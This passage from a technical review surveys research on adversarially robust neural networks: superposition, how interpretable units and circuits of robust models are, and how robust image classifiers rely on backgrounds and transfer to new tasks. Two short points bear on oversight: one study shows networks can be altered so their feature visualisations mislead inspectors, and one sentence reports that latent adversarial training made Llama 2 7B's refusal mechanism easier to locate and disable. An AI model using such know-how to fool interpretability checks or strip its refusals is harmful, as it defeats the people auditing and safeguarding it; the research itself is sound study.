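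Neither measure captures the overlap between feature directions, which is what an attacker would exploit. Whether a fourfold rise in the entropy count requires overlap depends on the starting count, but Bereska and colleagues present the ResNet-18 results relative to the standard network. If the count rose from a fifth of a layer's width to four fifths, every feature could still have a direction at right angles to the rest, whereas the same rise from near the layer's full width would force a great deal of overlap.

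Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that we don't yet know how common this mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary. The evidence supports this conclusion. The toy experiments are convincing for toy networks, and the ResNet-18 experiments show that adversarial training changes how a network uses its features, but not whether those features interfere less.

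Computing both measures on the same pairs of networks, at several widths and on both datasets, would show how much the measures actually disagree. To establish that superposition causes vulnerability in real classifiers, researchers would also need a way to change superposition without changing the rest of the network, which Gorton and Lewis say they lack. Bereska and colleagues suggest constraining superposition through the network's architecture. They also propose training one autoencoder jointly on a standard and a robust network, which could show whether the extra features in the deep layers are new or variants of features the standard network already had.

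## Are the units and circuits of robust models easier to interpret?

People find the units of a robust image classifier easier to understand than those of a standard one when they study computer-generated pictures of what each unit responds to, but the difference mostly disappears with real photographs. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, adversarial training greatly reduced the number of connections needed to reproduce 90% or more of one behaviour, but not the number needed to reproduce 85%.

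*Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of research on the insides of neural networks, lists as an established finding that ["more robust networks are more interpretable"]. Much of the evidence concerns gradients and representations of whole images, but explaining a network's mechanism requires working with smaller parts, such as units and circuits.

 The claim in *Toward Transparent AI* therefore needs testing on single units and on circuits.

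### Can people tell what a unit responds to?

In an image classifier, a unit is usually one channel of a layer, meaning a single filter applied across the whole image. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people can work out what these units respond to. They tested 767 units from nine models, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

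Each question concerned one unit. Participants saw nine reference images that activate the unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it weakly or negatively on the other. Two photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that activates the unit more. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

The reference images were either natural (photographs from ImageNet) or synthetic (feature visualisations). The method for making feature visualisations resembles the one Santurkar and colleagues used to make images with a robust classifier, but it starts from noise and raises one unit's activation instead of a class score.

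More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses. The team kept the 76,000 that passed its quality checks, which excluded people who failed obvious questions or answered implausibly fast. To treat the models equally, it chose the feature visualisation settings for each unit automatically, because the usual settings suit GoogLeNet, the network that most earlier work had studied. The team also required the synthetic images for each unit to activate it at least as strongly as any photograph did.

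There was good reason to expect robustness to make units easier to interpret. In a standard network, changing an image by following the gradient of a unit's activation alone tends to produce adversarial noise, which researchers suppress by shifting and rotating the image as they optimize it. A robust network has fewer directions in which noise raises a unit's activation.

With synthetic images, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. They also did better on it than on every other model except GoogLeNet. But natural images helped more than synthetic ones for every model, including the robust one. With them, people were right about 80% of the time, and few differences between models were statistically significant. The team had decided that a gap of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, and concluded that no training method or design it tested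 made units more interpretable in general.

When the reference images are photographs, success depends on whether the images that activate a unit have something visible in common. When they are synthetic, it also depends on the legibility of pictures made by following the gradient, which robust training is already known to improve. The robust model's advantage may therefore come from cleaner gradients rather than more meaningful units.

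Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification would predict this pattern. If adversarial training removes only a faint mixture that natural images barely activate, the photographs that activate a neuron most should stay much the same, while images optimised from noise should become cleaner. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't match units between the two networks.

### How far does the understanding go?

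Participants had to choose between photographs with the most extreme activations in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, for the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images they fell almost to chance. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder version.

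The harder version did not include the robust network, so the network's advantage might not hold there. This matters for arguments based on mechanisms, because most inputs activate a unit only moderately. A label such as "dog ears" may fit the photographs that activate a unit most but still be a poor predictor of how the unit responds to an ordinary photograph.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with software that estimates how similar two images look to people, so that they could test far more units. The software's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. They then used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, with natural reference images.

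Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate models tended to score lower. Robust models are usually less accurate, so from this trend alone we would expect the robust ResNet-50 to score higher than the ordinary one. Instead it ranks slightly lower, which again suggests that robustness helps little when the reference images are photographs.

A high score also doesn't mean that a unit detects anything complex. When the team tracked a ResNet-50 during training, its average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined. They suspect that early units detect simple things such as colours, which are easy to recognise, and that more complex detectors later replace them.

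Both studies mostly focus on understanding single units. Under superposition, a feature could be clear even when no single unit is. In a first comparison, however, the software did not score sparse autoencoder features systematically better than the original units.

### Why a clear picture can mislead

The robust network's advantage appeared only with synthetic images, so its value depends on how far people can trust them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a visualisation of a unit can be unrelated to how that unit responds to photographs.

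They did this first by tampering with Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). The team added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from visualisations in progress with 99.49% accuracy. Suppose a unit responds to feathers and someone wants its visualisation to show a doughnut. For photographs, the classifier's output switches off the doughnut signal and lets the feather signal through. For visualisations, it does the opposite. With a copy of this circuit for every unit in the last layer, the team could rearrange all the layer's visualisations, while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

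A second method needed no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team gave a ResNet-50 extra components that stay inactive until activation reaches the level visualisations produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Ordinary training might produce a milder version of the same split. To check, Geirhos and colleagues fed visualisations of each class through an unmodified Inception-V1 and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network.

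GoogLeNet was also the only model whose synthetic images helped people about as much as the robust network's did. So images can help people in the two-choice task even if the network processes them very differently from photographs. Running the same check on a robust network would show whether its clearer visualisations are also more faithful.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could reveal in principle. They proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, doesn't help predict its response to other images any better than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. For any network, there is another with the same two extreme images that responds very differently to other images.

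Their results leave some room for functions that change slowly. If a unit's activation f can change by at most L per unit of distance, then

$$f(x) \ge f_{\max} - L\,\|x - x_{\max}\|$$

so images close enough to the visualisation must also activate the unit strongly. Robust training tends to make networks change more slowly, which is a possible link between robustness and trustworthy visualisations.

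A useful guarantee would require a very small L, though. Suppose activations run from 0 to 1, and a photograph with 150,000 pixel values differs from the visualisation by about 0.3 at a typical pixel. The ℓ2 distance between them is then about 116, so L would have to be below 0.5/116, or about 0.004, to guarantee that the photograph's activation is nearer the maximum than the minimum. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 only discourages large changes within a distance of 3 from the training images.

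Better visualisation methods may also reduce the advantage of robust networks. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a blinded pilot study in which four people and two AI models rated visualisations of 100 autoencoder features. The raters found that a new method, EnergyDPS, produced clearer visualisations than two earlier methods. But they judged how clear the shared concept was, not how the feature would respond to a new image, so a visualisation they rated as clear could still misrepresent the feature.

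### A vision transformer trained on blur and noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found almost no change in a network's internal features after robustness training. They fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. This isn't adversarial training in the usual sense, because they didn't use an attack to find worst-case perturbations.

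Fine-tuning on blur or noise improved accuracy only on that kind of damage. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3% for the copy trained on the heaviest blur. When the team applied the final classifier to the network's intermediate layers, the correct answer also appeared in earlier layers of the fine-tuned copies.

Gao and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on a layer near the end of each network and compared the features active on an image with those active on its corrupted copy. The similarity between the two sets of features had nearly the same distribution in the fine-tuned and original networks. The team concluded that the gain in robustness may not involve fundamental changes in what the network represents.

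This is weak evidence about adversarial training. In the metamer experiments described earlier, random perturbations did not have the effect that worst-case ones did. The comparison also covered the positions in the network that correspond to image patches, but this classifier reads its answer from an extra position that gathers information from the patches, so a change there might not show up. And the similarity between two sets of features doesn't measure whether people can understand either set.

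### Matching a standard and a robust language model

To interpret a circuit, researchers need to know which components produce the behaviour, and here too the components that seem responsible may not be. A standard test case for finding circuits is indirect object identification. For example, given the prompt "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", a competent language model continues with "Anna".

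*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) studied the task in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu grouped their attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by where they attend, and disabled one group at a time. In Pythia 1B, disabling the heads that attend to the previous word cut accuracy by 82 percentage points. Disabling the heads that attend to the correct name, which look like the obvious source of the answer, raised accuracy by 7 points. The other two models depended most on different groups. A component's legible behaviour is therefore not enough to establish what it contributes.

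Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared standard and robust models by intervening on their circuits. All seven models started from the published GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and trained on the same additional billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. One trained normally, and six trained adversarially at different strengths.

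An attacker can't change a word by 1%, so Elimadi's attack changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token. It takes ten PGD steps and may move each embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length. The training loss mixes unchanged and attacked text:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where α is 0.2 or 0.5. The perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any real word, so robustness to them doesn't guarantee robustness to text that someone could type.

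Elimadi had first tried training from scratch, but the standard model chose the right name only 55.4% of the time, so there was no reliable behaviour to explain. A model trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step attack. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in image classifiers.

A smaller circuit would mean little if the robust model had become worse at the task, so Elimadi tested every model on 1,000 prompts, counting an answer as correct if the right name scored higher than the wrong one. The original GPT-2 Small got 99.7%, and all seven further-trained models got between 99.4% and 99.6%.

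A model can seem robust because its gradients mislead a weak attack, a problem called gradient masking. To check for this, Elimadi required the losses under a one-step attack and the ten-step attack to differ by no more than 0.10 nats. Four of the six adversarially trained models passed. Both attacks follow gradients, however, so a model whose gradients misled both would also pass.

For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the qualifying model that the attack degraded least. The attack raised this robust model's loss by 0.362 nats, compared with 1.642 for the standard model. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell to about 70% of its former value in the robust model and to about 19% in the standard one.

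### Simpler representations

Elimadi first measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations entering the eighth of each model's twelve blocks. Both autoencoders had 12,288 features and used 32 per token on average. The error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and the ranges from three training runs of each autoencoder didn't overlap. When all activations were scaled to the same length, the autoencoder's training loss was about 12% lower for the robust model.

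Gorton and Lewis found the same trend in ResNet-18s, and here too the cause could be less interference or fewer directions of variation. Elimadi also found that variation falls off faster from the most important directions to the least in more robust models, and presents this as confirmation that the simplicity isn't an artefact of the autoencoders. The faster fall-off also makes fewer directions of variation a more plausible cause, so the lower error isn't clear evidence of less superposition.

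The second measure was the number of autoencoder features involved in the naming task, meaning those active at one of the names or at the final word in at least one prompt. The standard model had 1,612 such features and the robust model had 1,196, or 26% fewer.

Elimadi then estimated how much each feature contributed to the preference for the correct name. Accounting for 90% of the total took 343 features in the standard model and 276 in the robust one, or 21% and 23% of the features involved. The robust model therefore had fewer features to inspect, but the contributions were not concentrated in a smaller share of them. Even 276 features is a lot to inspect for one simple task, and nobody tested whether people could understand them.

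### How many connections does the circuit need?

The third measure was circuit size. Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 other processing layers, with 32,491 connections, or edges, and found circuits within it.

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted copy in which the two names are swapped.
2. Estimate each edge's effect on the answer from gradients, averaged over five points between the two versions.
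3. Keep the k edges with the largest estimated effects, and give all the others the values they have on the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much of the model's original preference for the correct name remains.

If Y is the gap between the scores of the two names, the faithfulness of a circuit with k edges is

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

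For example, if Y is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a circuit that gives 2.4 has a faithfulness of 6.4/8, or 80%. Elimadi tested circuits of 16 sizes on 200 prompts and recorded the first size that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Model | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust, main comparison | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
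| Three other qualifying robust models | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, trained on a second text collection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust, trained on a second text collection | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the main comparison, the standard model needed fewer edges at 70%, and the two models tied at 85%. The robust model needed a quarter as many edges as the standard model at 90% and an eighth as many at 95%. On the second text collection, the robust model needed fewer edges at 70%. Robust models needed fewer edges at 90% and 95% in every comparison.

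Elimadi concludes that simpler representations don't reliably predict smaller circuits, because the result depends on how faithful the circuit must be. At 95% faithfulness, the robust model's circuit contains about 6% of its edges, while the standard model's contains almost half and so hardly isolates a mechanism.

The full curves make the difference look less dramatic.

| Edges kept | Standard model's faithfulness | Robust model's faithfulness |
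|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The standard model's faithfulness curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in circuit size. With 1,000 edges each, the models differ in faithfulness by only 4 points, but one is above the 90% threshold and the other is below it.

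Recording the first circuit size to reach a target also exaggerates the robust model's advantage at 95%. The model's faithfulness reaches 97% with 2,000 edges but falls to 92% with 4,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a factor of two instead of eight. The fourfold difference at 90% remains under this stricter rule.

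The sizes are also approximate because the grid is coarse. A result of 4,000 means that the size needed to reach the target is above 2,000 and at most 4,000. At 90%, the standard model's circuit could therefore be about two to eight times the size of the robust model's. At 85%, where the two models tie, either circuit could be nearly twice the size of the other.

### Is the mechanism itself smaller?

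The method finds a circuit by estimating each edge's effect from gradients. These estimates are more accurate when the model responds smoothly, and adversarial training makes models smoother. The method might therefore rank the robust model's edges more accurately and find a smaller circuit, even if the smallest possible circuits were the same size in both models. Elimadi also ranked edges by the size of their effect regardless of sign, which allows the circuit to include edges that work against the correct answer. To separate these possibilities, one could intervene directly on a sample of edges in both models and compare the measured effects with the estimates.

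A robust model would be easier to analyse with gradient-based tools in either case. But the smallest circuit that reached 90% still had 1,000 edges, and Elimadi did not work out what those edges do. A smaller circuit also may not predict behaviour on new inputs any better.

The replications are not fully independent, because all the robust models trained on the first text collection are compared with the same standard model. A quirk in that model's curve would affect all of those comparisons. The second collection adds one more standard model. Elimadi did not repeat the standard training with different random seeds or the circuit search with different prompts.

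Naming is also the only task on which the models performed equally well. In a second task, Elimadi had the models complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The score was the probability given to later years minus the probability given to the rest, and it was 0.671 for the standard model and 0.442 for the robust one. The robust model again needed fewer edges at 95% faithfulness (2,000 against 8,000), but at 90% both needed 256. Because the robust model was worse at the task, Elimadi doesn't count this as a test of the main result.

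Even the ability to pick the correct name may depend on the prompts. Xu reports that GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name on only 57% of prompts, while Elimadi reports 99.7% on prompts of a similar form. Elimadi's figure fits better with the earlier work that first described the naming circuit in this model. Still, the disagreement is a reason to repeat the comparison with differently worded prompts and with larger models.

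An easily located mechanism can also be a weakness. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training that perturbs a hidden layer concentrated the representation of refusal in Llama 2 7B, which made it easier to find and disable.

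## Do robust models rely on the right features when conditions change?

Adversarially trained image classifiers tend to rely more on backgrounds than standard classifiers, and they lose a larger share of their accuracy when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar settings. The effect is clearest after training against ℓ2 attacks. But they also adapt better to new tasks, rely less on texture, and keep some of their resistance to attacks when tested on new kinds of images.

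Adversarial training deals with tiny changes that an attacker picks to do the most harm. A natural shift, such as a new background, viewpoint or artistic style, is usually much larger but isn't chosen to fool the model. If a new background fills half of an ImageNet photograph and changes a typical pixel value there by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between the two photographs is about 82, while a common training budget is 3. Adversarial training therefore doesn't directly teach a model to ignore the change. It may even make the model rely more on backgrounds, because they survive small perturbations.

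### Why an attack can make a spurious feature useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derived when this happens in linear regression. The output Y depends on core features plus random noise. The other features are spurious and only correlate with the core ones in the training data. The model predicts ⟨X, θ⟩, the sum of each feature times its weight, and an attacker may add to X any perturbation δ with an ℓp norm of at most ε.

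Call the error without an attack e = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. The attack changes it to e − ⟨δ, θ⟩, so the attacker wants ⟨δ, θ⟩ to be as large as possible and opposite in sign to e. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

$$|\langle\delta,\theta\rangle| \le \|\delta\|_p\,\|\theta\|_q \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Some δ within the budget always reaches this limit, and reversing δ reverses the sign. The attacker can therefore make the two parts of the error add up, which gives

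$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\Big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

For a linear model this is exact, whereas the gradient penalty described earlier for deep networks was an approximation.

Suppose a spurious feature always equals a core feature in the training data. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one then makes the same predictions on that data as a model with a weight of 0.5 on each, but their penalties under attack can differ.

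| Attack | What ‖θ‖q measures | Weight of 1 on the core feature | Weights of 0.5 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of the weights' sizes | 1 | 1 |

If e is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, splitting the weight lowers the worst-case squared error from 0.36 to 0.21 under an ℓ2 attack and to 0.12 under an ℓ1 attack. An attacker with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget has to divide it between the two features or use it all on one, which now has half the weight. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight doesn't lower the error.

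Relying on the spurious feature makes predictions worse when the correlation breaks. If the core feature is 1 and the spurious feature is −1, the model that uses only the core feature still predicts 1, while the other predicts 0.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the scale of the features affects which one the model uses. Suppose the spurious feature is always three times as large as the core one. A weight of 1/3 on the spurious feature alone then gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and lowers the penalty norm from 1 to 0.33. If the spurious feature is only a third as large, it would need a weight of 3, so using the core feature gives the lower penalty. ℓ2 training would still use the small spurious feature a little, because the penalty is lowest with weights of 0.9 on the core feature and 0.3 on the spurious one.

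Real correlations are imperfect, so using a spurious feature usually increases the error when there is no attack. For normally distributed data, Moayeri and colleagues proved that the average worst-case loss is

$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

where σ_θ² is the mean squared error without an attack. A larger ε makes it more worthwhile to accept a larger σ_θ in return for a smaller norm. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training moved more of the weight onto the spurious features as the budget grew. When the team then disturbed the correlations, models that used all the features got worse faster than models restricted to the core ones.

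The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which fits an object and its background better than an object and its colour. It also describes the ideal solution with unlimited data, so it doesn't establish what a deep network will learn from a finite set of photographs.

### Twenty robust models on five benchmarks

Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty robust models with standard models of the same architectures. The robust models were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, each with one of five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) or five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255).

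| Benchmark | Test | Ten ℓ2 models | Ten ℓ∞ models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Swap the background for one from a random class | 9 lose more accuracy than the standard model | 5 lose more |
| Waterbirds | Put land birds on water and water birds on land | All 10 lose more | 6 lose more |
| RIVAL10 | Add noise to the object or to the background | Relative sensitivity to the object falls | Falls |
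| Salient ImageNet-1M | Add noise inside or outside the core region | Relative sensitivity to the core region falls | No such fall |
| ObjectNet | Photograph household objects in new settings, positions and views | Keep a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy | Keep a smaller share |

ImageNet-9 gives the most direct evidence about backgrounds. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have the same visible signs of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a misleading background. When the backgrounds changed from same-class to random, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

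That robust network is an extreme case, with an ImageNet accuracy of only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for the standard one. The gaps on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget, so training with a small budget to get legible gradients should increase background reliance less.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on each network to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The results therefore show how easily a new classifier learns to use background information in a network's existing features, which is not quite the same as how much the original ImageNet classifier used it.

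The ObjectNet result is harder to interpret. Moayeri and colleagues treat ObjectNet's shift as affecting only spurious features, but an unusual angle also changes how the object itself looks. For example, a chair has a different outline when seen from above. The team divided ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy to adjust for the robust models' lower accuracy, but this may not be enough, since a weaker model could lose proportionally more on any set of hard photographs. Standard models with equally low ImageNet accuracy would make a better comparison.

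As a partial check, the team calculated the same ratio for ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to the whole image and so leaves the link between object and background intact. This ratio was roughly equal for robust and standard models.

In another experiment, the team planted a spurious feature and measured its effect on robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green, using one colour mostly for the first five classes and the other mostly for the last five. The tint changed a colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget. ResNet-18s with ordinary training were more accurate when the tint predicted the class more reliably, and this advantage was up to four times as large under attack. The attacked test images kept the same link between tint and class. A spurious feature can therefore make a model harder to attack, unlike the non-robust features discussed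 earlier, which make a model easier to attack.

### Has anyone replicated the background result?

Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on 21 more models with six other designs, including ten robust Wide ResNet-50s. For the Wide ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-9 was 50% larger than for the standard version. The ℓ2 results held up across the other designs, but some ℓ∞ networks relied on backgrounds less than the standard one did. The team said their theory doesn't explain this lower reliance. It can explain why an ℓ∞ model would ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would rely on one less than a standard model does.

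This extension comes from the same team and uses the same benchmarks, so it isn't an independent replication. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet models, cites the result as established but doesn't retest it. It also cites work that found a model's reliance on spurious features depends more on its training data than on its training method. If so, choosing better data may matter more than choosing between standard and adversarial training.

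In the closest follow-up, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) used only artificial data. Each input has a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with a set probability. Each feature's values form two bell-shaped clusters, and the feature is easier to use when its clusters are farther apart. To make the mathematics manageable, they trained one linear classifier, perturbed the training data to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the attack at every step, gave similar patterns in their experiments.

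Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy on balanced test data when the spurious feature was easier to use and strongly correlated with the label. But ℓ∞ perturbations could improve accuracy when the correlation was moderate or when the core feature was easier to use.

Ease of use matters because an attack can weaken the harder-to-use feature proportionally more. Suppose both features have a spread of 1, and their clusters are centred at ±2 for the core feature and ±1 for the spurious one. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.5 moves the centres to ±1.5 and ±0.5. The core signal goes from twice to three times as strong as the spurious one, so training on the attacked data favours the core feature. If the spurious feature's clusters are centred at ±2 and the core feature's at ±1, the same attack favours the spurious feature.

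This could explain why some of Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ∞ models relied less on backgrounds. But, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a way to measure how easily a model can use the object or the background in a real photograph. So far, the evidence for the ℓ2 result comes from one team's tests of many models, and the ℓ∞ result is mixed.

### Robust models adapt better to new tasks

Robust networks do well when reused for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted standard and robust ImageNet networks to 12 other image collections, including aircraft, birds, food and scenes. They either kept the network fixed and trained only a new linear classifier on its last layer of features, or retrained the whole network from its existing weights.

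When the team kept the network fixed, the robust models were more accurate on all 12 collections, averaging 73.6% against 68.5%. More than half of the gain came from CIFAR-10 (95.5% against 81.3%) and CIFAR-100 (81.2% against 60.1%). The average gain on the other ten was 2.7 points. When the team retrained the whole network, the average gain across all 12 was only 0.8 points, and several differences were not statistically significant.

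The two CIFAR collections benefited from much larger training budgets than most of the others did. Their images are tiny, and Salman and colleagues had to enlarge them to ImageNet size. To test whether resolution explained the difference, they shrank the images in every collection to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again. The effect of the budget then looked much the same on every collection. Robust features may therefore be especially useful when images lack fine detail.

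Robust networks transfer well despite their lower ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy still matters. Among six network designs with the same ℓ2 budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 after adaptation. Salman and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy each help transfer.

Robust networks can transfer better to new tasks while relying more on backgrounds. The new classifier is trained and tested on images from the same collection, so any link between background and label usually holds in both sets. Background features can help, for instance in recognising scenes. The Waterbirds experiment also trained a new final layer on a fixed network, but the link did not hold for half of the birds in its test set, and there the robust networks' features were a disadvantage.

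### Shape and texture

Standard ImageNet networks often recognise objects by texture, such as an elephant's skin, where people would go by the outline. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes this. They used photographs repainted in another style, which replaces textures but mostly keeps outlines, and photographs cut into shuffled patches, which breaks up outlines but mostly keeps local texture. These tests, and heat maps of the pixels important to the networks' predictions, indicated that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape.

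This fits the earlier account in which adversarial training discourages reliance on faint textures. But backgrounds also have shapes, such as a horizon or a row of trees, so a network that prefers shape doesn't necessarily rely on the object. It can stop depending on the texture of a bird's feathers and depend more on the shoreline behind the bird.

Robust networks' bias towards shape seems to come largely from how they combine low-level features, rather than from individual neurons that detect shapes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that the hidden neurons of these networks are not strongly biased towards either shape or texture, and that most are generalists that detect low-level features.

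A preference for shape probably doesn't fully explain the transfer results either. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with repainted textures that pushes networks to rely on shape without adversarial training. The robust networks transferred better on every dataset in that comparison. But training on repainted images could have drawbacks of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

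### New domains without retraining

In many applications, nobody can retrain the model for each new setting. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained ResNet-50s on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind left out of training. In the PACS dataset, for example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. The robust networks were trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

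| Collection | Standard model, clean accuracy in the new domain | Robust model, clean accuracy in the new domain | Robust model, robust accuracy in familiar domains | Robust model, robust accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic styles) | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
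| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from hospitals) | 93.6% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

The standard models' robust accuracy was below 0.5% in every new domain, so a good deal of the robustness from adversarial training usually carried over. The hospital result is less impressive than it looks because the task has only two answers, tumour or no tumour. If half of the tissue images contain a tumour, a program that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack.

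The robust model had lower clean accuracy in the new domain in every case. Alhamoud and colleagues contrast this with the transfer results, and attribute the difference to transfer allowing training on the new domain. They also found that TRADES, which gave more robustness, mostly gave lower clean accuracy in new domains.

TerraIncognita is the most relevant collection for studying backgrounds, because its domains are camera locations, each with its own fixed scenery. The standard model's accuracy fell from 86.7% at familiar locations to 44.1% at a new one, so it kept about 51% of its accuracy. The robust model's fell from 71.6% to 27.5%, so it kept only 38%. On the hospital images, which have no scenery to learn, both models kept 96%. These results are consistent with robust models relying more on backgrounds. But new locations also differ in lighting, distance and camera angle, and Alhamoud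 and colleagues didn't test the cause.

They also tested randomized smoothing, the averaging method described earlier. On PACS, the average guaranteed radius for pixel changes was only about 6% smaller in the new domain. The guarantee still covers only small changes to each new image, so a model can be provably stable around a sketch it recognised for the wrong reason.

### Robustness across hundreds of models

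Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest such comparison, *OODRobustBench*, with 706 robust models. They tested the models on 15 kinds of image damage and eight natural shifts, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Under these shifts, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, 20 points for ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 models, and 27 points for ImageNet models.

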